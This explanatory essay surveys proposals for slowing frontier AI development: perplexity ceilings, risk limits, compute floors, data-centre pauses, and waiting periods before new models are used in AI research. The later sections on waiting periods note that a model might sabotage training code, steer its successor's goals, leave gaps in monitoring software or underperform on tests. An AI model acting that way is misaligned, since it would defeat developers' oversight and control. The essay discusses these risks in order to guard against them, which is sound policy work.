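On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on AI's intelligence relative to people's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

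They suggest measuring progress with *perplexity* alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, one fragment (or "token") at a time. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. The middle column below converts OpenAI's scores into typical probabilities, using a geometric average and assuming natural logarithms.

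| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New capabilities that he can't yet identify |

The last row is a forecast, not a proposed limit. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He hasn't named a number or a date.

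Perplexity is useful because it can keep falling after a model reaches the maximum score on ordinary tests. It also measures the result of pretraining regardless of whether people or AI systems found the improvements. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for limits on AI development.

But a ceiling based only on perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The ceiling would have missed most of the progress in between. A company near the ceiling could also keep the same pretrained model and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

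No one knows how low the score can go, either. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller falls in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, equal steps in the score could allow increasingly large jumps in capability.

Comparing laboratories is another problem. They train on different data, test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so a model that uses them can have a worse score per token without being a worse model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests using bits per byte instead:

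bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

For example, a score of 0.80 with tokens averaging four bytes and a score of 0.60 with tokens averaging three bytes both equal about 0.29 bits per byte.

This corrects for token length but not for the choice of test. OpenAI's published scores are measured on its internal code, which outsiders can't normally use. Microsoft had permission to use that code and divided text into tokens the same way, so it could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Suleyman calls this a special case. A regulator would need a test set that it could run on every company's model but that no company could train on.

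Another problem is that Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, and a perplexity score doesn't show how a model compares with a person. Their first condition for further progress is instead "monitorability", roughly whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman calls the ceiling a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

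OpenAI also hasn't specified who would enforce the limit. Amodei's version gives that role to a government agency, which could block the training or deployment of a model that lacks adequate safeguards. The agency would also choose the capability thresholds, so both companies have postponed the hardest technical decision, which is where to set the limit.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly. A government would appoint several independent groups and give them employee-level access to each frontier company. Each group would use the company's safety case and its own observations to estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay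 below a maximum.

A company could meet a limit on risk without slowing down if it found another way to reduce risk. It might choose a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily, or withdraw a model that tried to influence its successor's goals. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on risk would also reward strong evidence of safety by letting the company go faster.

In the project's example with three companies, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to surpassing top human experts at almost all intellectual work. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%. They think regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project converts the 40% into a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each company.

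The arithmetic works if the period lasts 17 months. Three companies would then operate for a combined 51 company-months, each with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe:

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

But the ceiling is partly meant to make this period longer. If the period lasted 30 months, the same monthly risk would give a total of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57% a month. The total also depends on the number of companies. Five companies at 1% a month for 17 months would bring it to about 57%. To limit the total risk, a regulator would have to set a risk budget for the whole industry and divide it among the companies over time.

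The calculation also treats each company's risk as independent. If all three relied on the same flawed safety method, they might fail together. In the extreme case where they always failed in the same month, the total risk over 17 months would be only about 16%.

The project calls even its intended result of 1% "enormously high", comparing it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. It chose the figure to show what might be achievable in a race, and says companies might still struggle to meet it.

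The larger difficulty is measuring the risk. Assessors have no past AI takeovers to check their estimates against, and it's unclear how they would distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.5%. METR's existing report on risks at several companies gives no numerical estimates. Companies would also press assessors for low figures, and a monthly limit would give companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years to produce results.

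Carlsmith's argument for safety cases doesn't depend on such precise numbers. He thinks AI companies should have to provide safety arguments at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants or commercial aircraft, and that a neutral third party should check them. An assessor wouldn't need to know the exact risk to reject a plan that has no answer to an obvious failure. Safety cases are therefore a more credible way to block badly prepared projects than to hold the whole industry to 1% risk.

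### Starting now or waiting

The AI Futures Project is confident that strong restrictions should begin at about the point it calls "Automated Coder", when AI companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting strong restrictions today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

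The case for waiting to slow down is that extra time becomes more valuable as models become more capable. Strong restrictions now would mostly add time before coding is automated, and would add less to the more dangerous period afterwards. They might also use up some of the US lead over China before it is most needed. People who expect automated coding in 2030 have more reason to wait than those who expect it in 2027.

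One reason to start now is that a government might never carry out a plan to act later. Its leaders could change their minds, or experts could still be arguing about automated coding when companies passed more dangerous milestones. Experts are likely to disagree because the definition of automated coding depends on what a company would do in a choice it never faces. A regulator would need a trigger that is easier to observe, such as the drop in output when a company's teams work without AI for a week.

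Early restrictions would also give companies time to improve security and set a precedent that makes later action easier. Amodei thinks it is already time to slow down to a safe speed, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Pachocki's forecast also supports acting early, since he thinks a rush of AI-led advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

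The whole AI Futures team supports trying moderate restrictions immediately so that officials and companies can learn how to run them. The team thinks the US government could order companies to slow down today with little setup, but that practice would make the restrictions more effective and less costly. A trial would be useful on either forecast, because a government that had never tested an unreleased model or inspected a company's compute records would otherwise have to learn how during the most dangerous period.

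## Limiting computing power or moving it to other uses

A government that wanted to slow AI quickly could start by restricting how companies use the chips they already have. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed two rules on how frontier companies divide their compute. One would pause capability research, and the other would let a small amount resume.

### An inference-only pause

Under the stopgap rule, a company could use its compute only to run models for outside customers, and any chips it didn't need for that would sit idle. The company couldn't train models, run experiments or have its own models write research code. Customers would keep access to the models they already use, and the company would keep the revenue from serving them.

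The rule's main attraction is that it is simple. Auditors would only have to check that the chips were serving real customers, so a government could impose the pause with little preparation and replace it once officials were ready to supervise some training. The project suggests that it might be best to skip the pause and begin with a milder restriction if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off.

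Research wouldn't stop completely. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, which would let the same chips do more after the pause. Companies could also stockpile AI-generated data for later training, perhaps even through their customers. For example, an outside company could use a model to attempt thousands of programming tasks, grade the results and send them back as training data. To prevent this, the project would have frontier companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data or other records of external use.

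These promises may not cover a frontier company that pays to use another's model to write its research code. The seller would count the work as external inference, and the buyer would use none of its own compute for it. This wouldn't matter much during a full pause, because the buyer couldn't run experiments with the code, but it would matter once research resumed.

The pause would also stop most safety research, since that needs compute too. The project would like to exempt some of it, but a regulator would then have to decide what counts as safety research. Without an exemption, a long pause would waste some of the time it gained. Companies could also struggle to find enough customers. One that had used 60% of its compute for research would suddenly have two and a half times as much to sell, so it would probably have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

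### Compute floors of 70% and 25%

The longer-lasting rule would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for published safety research, though it could donate the safety share to outside nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, including training, experiments and AI labour. Either minimum could slow progress by itself if it were high enough, but the project combines them to balance safety against what companies could realistically accept.

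When the project estimates the effect of these floors, it counts the capability share as 10%. Some safety research also makes models more capable. A method that gets models to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes them both safer and more useful. The project assumes that the safety share would advance capability as much as an extra 5% of compute spent on it directly:

5% + (1/5 × 25%) = 10%

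The slowdown would then be the same as under a 90% floor for external inference with no safety floor.

The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The table below is for a company that previously used 60% of its compute for research. Its figures are based on the square-root rule from the simple growth model and assume that total compute stays fixed, so they aren't the project's own forecasts.

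| Part of safety compute that advances capability | Effective capability share | Length of a stage that would have taken 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 42 months |
| One fifth | 10% | 29 months |
| All | 30% | 17 months |

A company could still gain research compute by growing, but this would be expensive because it would have to add 19 chips to other uses for every chip it added to capability research. Under the project's proposal, officials would regularly measure the capability of the best internal models and adjust the floors if it rises too quickly or too slowly.

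The project thinks a government would find it hard to use the floors against a company it disliked, because every company would face the same percentages. But those percentages could affect companies differently. A start-up with few customers would struggle to fill 70% of its chips, while a company with a popular product might already be close to the floor.

### Why the safety research would be public

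A regulator could instead let companies keep their safety research private and check that it really is safety research. According to the project, this would probably be very difficult. Companies know more about their work than any regulator does, and most research probably contributes to both safety and capability.

Companies have less reason to do capability research if they must share it with competitors. A publication requirement would therefore leave much less to decide, and an auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything.

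This makes some of the safety research less useful. The most realistic experiments use a company's production code and newest algorithms, which it doesn't want competitors to see. The company might therefore experiment on simpler systems, and the results might not apply to its best models. Stricter publication rules would make the floor easier to enforce but would give companies more reason to avoid realistic experiments.

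As a compromise, the project proposes starting with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish all results by default. They would also publish their code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any capability advances. Officials would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to around 25%.

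The project credits Evan Hubinger of Anthropic with inspiring the idea. It expects a trial with a floor of 5–20% to bring the greatest direct benefits of any trial it proposes. A trial could also test the one-fifth assumption, because auditors could see which published findings companies later used in their frontier models.

A private version is still possible, in which auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The regulator would use those estimates to set the floor. This would allow realistic experiments, but it relies on the same difficult judgements that publication is meant to avoid. Starting with the small public trial seems better, since the auditors would learn to make those judgements while mistakes would still do little harm.

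### Caps on training, research and chips

Compute floors limit research by requiring other uses. A government could also cap research directly or limit the supply of compute.

| What the government limits | What companies could still do | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a single training run | Experiments, smaller runs, further training of old models | New models arrive later |
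| Total research compute | Better-chosen experiments within the limit | More compute for existing services |
| New chips | Any research on the chips they have | Less capacity for all AI services |
| New power or data centres | Any research at existing sites | Less capacity for all online services |

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called in *Close the Gates* (2024) for an indefinite limit on the total computation used to train any one neural network, and another on how fast the network can run. He estimated that training a model like GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ calculations and that running it at the speed of human thought took 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A speed limit on each network wouldn't by itself stop a company from running thousands of copies, and Aguirre expected other limits to be necessary.

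Aguirre thought the training figure might mark the boundary between systems that compete with humans and systems that surpass them. But the largest systems of the time already used one to ten times that amount. The government would also have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

The computation used to make a model is also hard to count. Aguirre notes that a developer needs considerably less computation if it starts from an existing model, either by training it further or by using it to train a new one. To stop developers from replacing one large run with a series of small ones, a regulator would have to count the computation behind every earlier model that contributed. A developer that had built on another company's model might not know that figure.

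A cap on total research compute avoids this problem because it covers experiments, small runs and AI labour as well as the final run. A fixed cap also doesn't rise when a company buys more chips. But the regulator has to decide how much compute each company gets. Equal allowances would hurt the largest companies most, while allowances based on past use would protect their lead. Taxes on research compute, which the AI Futures Project lists as an alternative to fixed limits, would let companies continue their most valuable experiments, but the richest companies could avoid much of the slowdown by paying the tax.

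Limits on new chips are easier to observe, but they let companies decide which uses to cut. Suppose a company expected to have 200 units of compute next year, 120 for research and 80 for customers, and a limit on chips reduces the total to 100. It could give 80 units to research and 20 to customers. Research would then lose a third of its expected compute, while customers would lose three quarters of theirs. The lost revenue would discourage this, but a company that thought it was close to automating its research might accept it. A government that wanted the cut to fall on research would also have to require companies to reserve a minimum amount of compute for customers.

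### The Texas data centre pause

Texas tried limiting data centres in 2026, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. No project could move forward until regulators had finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

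Abbott was worried about electricity and water. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 gigawatts of new power, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. About 90% of the requested power was for data centres. Abbott also complained that some data centres had failed to answer a required survey about their water and power use.

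The order covered cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage as well as AI processing, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A new site for storing hospital records would have had to wait along with a site for training frontier models. Every data centre already in operation could still be used for capability research.

Developers who could afford to generate their own electricity could also avoid the pause more easily. Projects that generated power on site and never connected to the grid were probably exempt, as were those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as the remaining workaround and says this workaround leads to construction near rural communities. A frontier AI company can probably afford its own power plant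 more easily than a small cloud provider.

Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that the pause could affect how ERCOT, the grid operator, forecasts long-term demand and assesses the grid's reliability. The audit was supposed to help with both, among other things.

On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The state's environmental agency suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required applications on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The shutdown may well have inconvenienced applicants unconnected to data centres.

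FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, including at least one to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the separate pause on grid connections had ended. The grid pause may continue for some time, because Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed stricter laws.

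It's hard to say how much computing capacity Texas has delayed. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study. The chair of the state's utility commission had already said that much of the requested demand would never arrive. The headline figure of 474 gigawatts therefore greatly overstates how much the pause delayed.

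Other places have taken similar or stronger steps. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* links to a September report that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new applications. Texas campaigners want a full moratorium. They and many residents object to the projects' pollution and their water and electricity use, so a broad ban could satisfy them.

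Banning AI data centres would be a poor way to slow capability research specifically. The Institute for Progress calls a proposed ban "draconian" because it would also prevent people from using new AI resources to solve other problems. If the aim is to gain time before AI systems can automate research, rules on how companies use existing compute would take effect sooner and do less harm to everyone else.

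### Moving resources to safety and defence

A limit on capability research frees chips and people for other work, and the benefit of a slowdown depends partly on what that work is. Work on alignment and monitoring might make it safe to resume capability research sooner. Other work could help society withstand dangerous AI that someone else builds.

The Institute for Progress thinks better defences would raise the level of capability at which a slowdown becomes necessary. They would also remain useful if a slowdown failed. The institute estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models (which users can download and run themselves) trail the frontier by about eight months. It expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. A US company would not prevent this by delaying its next model.

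Extra compute could be especially useful for computer security. The institute's proposed "Operation Patchlight" would give AI tools and free compute for three years to defenders of critical infrastructure so they could find and fix flaws in open-source software before attackers exploited them. Its "Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The institute says AI's cyber abilities double roughly every five months, so this work would have to continue as models improved.

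Compute would help less against biological attacks, because defenders need factories, stockpiles and detection networks, which a government couldn't get by telling AI companies to use their chips differently. Attackers mainly need information and practical know-how, which AI might provide, though the measured help to novices wasn't significant as of mid-2025. The institute recommends spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for pathogens. It also recommends screening DNA orders and keeping larger reserves of respirators.

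The institute would rather use incentives than compute floors. It suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI, could sign contracts to subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. The centre would also plan how to move researchers and chips in an emergency without ruining the companies. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they are offered subsidies, but the subsidies might add safety research without reducing capability research. To slow progress, a contract would have to require the company to give something up in return.

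### Spreading existing AI

Companies could also use the freed resources to help people benefit from existing models. The Institute for Progress suggests using the compute to run models for outside users and moving staff to new applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It thinks this might spread the benefits of AI more widely than focusing on internal research.

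Moving computing power from training new models to running existing ones would reduce one of the main drawbacks of a slowdown, since people could get some new medicines and services without waiting for more capable models. But even with cheap computing power, hospitals and businesses would need time to change how they work, and a company's best training engineers may not be the right people to help them. Wider use also gives more people access to any dangerous abilities current models have, so spreading the models safely also depends on work to defend against those abilities.

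### Building tools in place of superhuman systems

Aguirre wants redirection to last much longer. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that developers should keep building "Tool AI" but not systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. An auction bot, for example, is autonomous but narrow and not very capable, while AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the three properties would still be allowed, though Aguirre thinks they would need much more careful management.

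Aguirre also wants people to stay in control of these tools and make the important decisions. Any system that acted on its own would need a guarantee limiting what it could do. The guarantee would include a number for how likely a failure is and good reason to believe that number. One way to provide it is formal verification, in which developers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Developers can do this today for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will extend the method to much larger programs, perhaps including AI systems themselves, but he admits this is very ambitious.

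He proposes that the US government pay for some of this through an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI, which would fund formal verification, security features built into chips, verifiably secure software and the use of AI in science.

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up superhuman general systems. Doctors and biologists could still use powerful tools to speed up their research. He concedes that cures would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that people can always build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit.

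That is more convincing for a wait of a few years than for an indefinite one. At the yearly death rate of 0.75% that Carlsmith uses, about 14% of people would die during a 20-year wait.

Tools have also become harder to distinguish from forbidden systems. Aguirre says most current AI leaves the important decisions to people, but Claude, under supervision, already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Some frontier models may already be near the combination he wants to rule out. If so, governments would have to restrict existing products as well as future ones, which would cost companies and their customers much more.

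His limit on training compute could even undermine its own purpose. Keep The Future Human predicts that companies would respond by putting their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised. Some of that work would produce useful narrow tools, but some would also help developers build more capable general models without exceeding the limit.

Narrow tools can be dangerous too. The Institute for Progress points to research showing that current AI models can design working viral genomes. A program that did only this would be neither general nor autonomous, so it would count as a tool. Aguirre accepts that people could misuse such tools and would restrict the public release of the most powerful ones, much as governments restrict information about nuclear weapons and explosives.

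## Limiting the use of new AI models in AI research

A government could also restrict which AI models a company's researchers use. It could require a waiting period like Anthropic's, which keeps a newly trained model out of capability research for a set time but lets the company sell it to customers. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

### Three lengths of wait

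Dario Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The proposal is one of five principles for frontier AI legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls it a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

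Amodei treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models for routine jobs, such as writing code that filters training data. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other extreme, and he thinks no company should allow it. He proposes the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter, though The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen it over time. The technology writer Michael Parekh notes in *AI* (2026) that Amodei describes the wait and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

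The AI Futures Project suggests nine months. It thinks this rule could be as good as the compute floors but hasn't studied it in as much depth. It recommends choosing one or the other, although a government could combine the nine-month rule with the minimum for published safety research.

| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60–90 days at first | Nine months |
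| Who could change it | Anthropic | A government agency | The US government |
| New models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | All |
| Safety research | Exempt | Outside the ban, which covers capability research | Exempt if auditors can enforce the distinction |

Anthropic's recent schedule shows how much the length of the wait matters. The company finished training runs for its three latest unreleased models one or two months apart, so a 14-day wait on each model would end before the next was finished. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic would often finish a model before it could use the previous one for research. If the nine-month rule were already in force, the company couldn't use any of the three for research until at least April 2027.

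### What people could do during the wait

Evaluators could use the time to look for dangerous abilities or hidden goals before a model starts helping to develop the next one. Two weeks is very little for this. METR spent eleven weeks studying the acceleration at Anthropic. That study covered a whole company rather than one model, but it suggests that a thorough investigation can take most of Amodei's 90 days.

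The AI Futures Project is particularly worried about sabotage. A model that writes training code might insert flaws that people miss, or influence its successor to share its goals instead of the developers'. Keeping the newest models out of research would mean it takes longer before the models doing that work are capable of such sabotage.

A long enough wait could also let the public use a model before the company's researchers do, which the project thinks would help society respond. Companies now use new models internally for weeks or months before release, so a 14-day wait usually wouldn't be long enough to put the public first. A waiting period also doesn't force a company to release a model at all. According to Parekh, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Its researchers could therefore start using a new model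 after two weeks, while the public still couldn't.

People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to oppose a waiting period than a cut in compute, because researchers lose little by waiting for a model that is barely more useful than the old one. The wait slows research much more if each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a company takes 6 months to build its next model, and each later generation takes two thirds as long as the one before. The first five generations take 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 months, or 15.6 months in total. The time for n generations is:

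6 + 6 × (2/3) + … + 6 × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ = 18 × [1 − (2/3)ⁿ]

The total approaches 18 months but never reaches it, so any number of generations would fit within that time. Real generations couldn't shrink forever, because training and experiments take time, but several could pass before outsiders had finished studying the first.

If the company has to wait three months before each generation and does no work on the next model in the meantime, five generations take 15.6 + 5 × 3 = 30.6 months. The total time is also no longer limited to 18 months, since the waits alone add up to 30 months over ten generations. The first generation takes one and a half times as long as it would without the wait, and the fifth takes about three and a half times as long.

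By contrast, halving the speed of research would still let any number of generations fit within 36 months.

A 14-day wait also removes the limit, but it makes little difference at first. With the wait, five generations take about 17.9 months, and ten take 22.3 months instead of 17.7.

The totals that include a wait are all upper bounds, because people and older models keep working during it. The last column of the table below assumes that research continues at the speed the best permitted model allows, and that the same pattern held before the example begins.

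| Wait | Five generations if work stops during each wait | Five generations if work continues with older models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 months | 15.6 months |
| 14 days | 17.9 months | 16.4 months |
| Three months | 30.6 months | 20.2 months |
| Nine months | 60.6 months | 26.7 months |

During a 14-day wait, researchers using the previous model get two thirds as much done as they would with the new one, so they lose about five days of work rather than 14. Even the nine-month wait adds only 11 months over five generations. The wait still prevents an unlimited number of generations from arriving by any fixed date, because research speed in any period depends on models finished before the wait. But each generation takes less time than the last.

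Häggström makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's 14-day wait. If people lose control of AI after six more generations, and no progress happens during the waits, the rule would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He thinks the real gain could be much smaller, because six generations may be far too high an estimate and some work would continue during the waits.

The true effect depends on how much each new model adds to research, which nobody has measured well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The Indian Express writes that, in the same study, staff with the strongest internal model reported twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports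 are unreliable, but they suggest that going back one or two models would make researchers considerably less productive while leaving them with much of AI's help.

For now, people could also do much of the most important work during a waiting period. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. A waiting period would therefore have a larger effect if AI later took over that work.

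The AI Futures Project's own modelling gives a similar result. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the project's compute floors at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. But the project thinks the rule still has the main weakness of a constant limit on compute, which is that it adds most of the extra time too early.

### Capping capability instead of age

A government could instead ban AI researchers from using any model above a certain capability level, for example by setting a maximum score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. A model above the limit would stay banned however old it was. In the earlier example, if researchers could use only the first new model and older ones, every later generation would take four months. Five generations would take 22 months and ten would take 42. Companies could still speed up research by running more copies of the permitted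 models, so the government might eventually need to limit compute as well.

The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent cap would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high. Otherwise the government would have to raise it over time. The strictest version would ban AI from AI research altogether.

The nine-month rule relies less on reliable tests than a cap does, because it depends mostly on a date. METR's evaluators report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. That makes the nine-month rule more attractive than a cap, particularly if a company would benefit from its model scoring badly.

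Anthropic's rule and Amodei's proposal don't entirely avoid the problem, since they apply only to models more capable than earlier ones. A company could build a series of slightly better models and argue that none was a significant advance. The AI Futures Project's rule would prevent this by covering every new model, but researchers would also have to wait nine months to use a small, cheap model no more capable than their old ones.

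### When training ends

One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that it would be hard to define the end of training. Developers may keep adjusting a model long after pretraining, even after its release. If the wait began after pretraining, a company could spend the whole wait on reinforcement learning and have a much more capable model ready for research when it ended. Evaluators would have had little or no time to study the finished version.

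If every later change restarted the wait, companies would have a reason to put off small repairs, including safety fixes. A better rule might start the wait after the last training run that substantially improves capability and let auditors approve minor updates. But that rule would again require someone to measure capability.

It's also unclear whether researchers could use a partly trained version while training continued, because Anthropic's promise covers the first 14 days after training. A law could close this gap by treating every saved version as part of the new model.

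### What counts as assistance

AI has helped build AI for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff using early chatbots to write short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025. A new model could also generate training data, score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or diagnose why an experiment failed. According to Lorica, what counts as AI-driven self-improvement is an open question for regulators.

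A narrow definition of use in AI research would cover only models that design or run experiments, so a researcher could still ask the new model for an idea and have an older model write the code. A broader definition would also cover that conversation, though auditors might never find out about it.

Controlling access may be simpler. The company could keep a new model off the systems that hold its research code and training data, and stop research staff from using it elsewhere. Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, according to Parekh, though it does this for security. Access controls would block some harmless uses, but auditors could check the controls without reading and classifying every conversation.

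The rule would also have to prevent companies from passing new abilities to old models. A developer could train a two-year-old model on a new model's answers and claim that the result was still two years old. The regulator could prevent this by treating any retrained model as new. The rule would have to cover competitors' models too, or a company could use a rival's latest release while waiting to use its own.

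### Exemptions for safety work

If safety researchers may use a new model immediately while their colleagues in capability research have to wait, the safety researchers get a head start. This head start would be short with a 14-day wait, but with a nine-month wait, safety researchers could be working with models several generations ahead, which might help them catch up.

However, many projects serve both purposes, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic for deciding for itself which work qualifies. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches finds no mention in his essay of anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model. A log would be an easy first improvement, because it would let an evaluator examine doubtful cases afterwards.

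The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests restricting safety research to the compute reserved for published work, where companies have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research.

An exemption also weakens the protection against sabotage. If a new model with hidden goals helped write the software that monitors its successor, it could leave gaps for the successor to exploit. Evaluators could at first limit a new model to tasks whose results people or older models can check, then let it help with monitoring once they have studied it.

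### Capability built up out of sight

The same reader worried that companies would build up capability without learning from real use whether their models were safe. A company could train several models in a row with the help of older ones and keep them all unreleased. Each would eventually become available for research with no record of how it behaved outside the company. Zvi pointed out that the acceleration at Anthropic shows up clearly only when people count unreleased models, which suggests that outsiders might not notice the build-up.

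If companies released a new model to the public before using it for research, customers would find some of its problems. But releasing a model just to gather this evidence would be a bad idea if it gave people dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks. Outside evaluators could instead test each internal model as soon as it was trained and publish a general measure of its capability.

The build-up would matter most if the government suddenly ended the rule. In the example with a nine-month wait and continuing work, the company finishes its fifth model after 26.7 months, while its researchers are still using the second. If the rule ended that day, they could switch to the fifth and work about 3.4 times as fast. Shortening the wait in steps would let researchers adopt one new model at a time and give evaluators a chance to reverse course if something went wrong.

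## Slowing down by company decision or by agreement between companies

A company can slow down without waiting for a law, because it controls its own chips and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so more than once in 2026, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Some research use of frontier models, then reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning, longer for some other work |
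| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, riskier reinforcement learning | Other reinforcement learning | Up to several weeks, longer for some training |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Training of frontier models, from 1 October | No end date reported |
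| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment work, among other things | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

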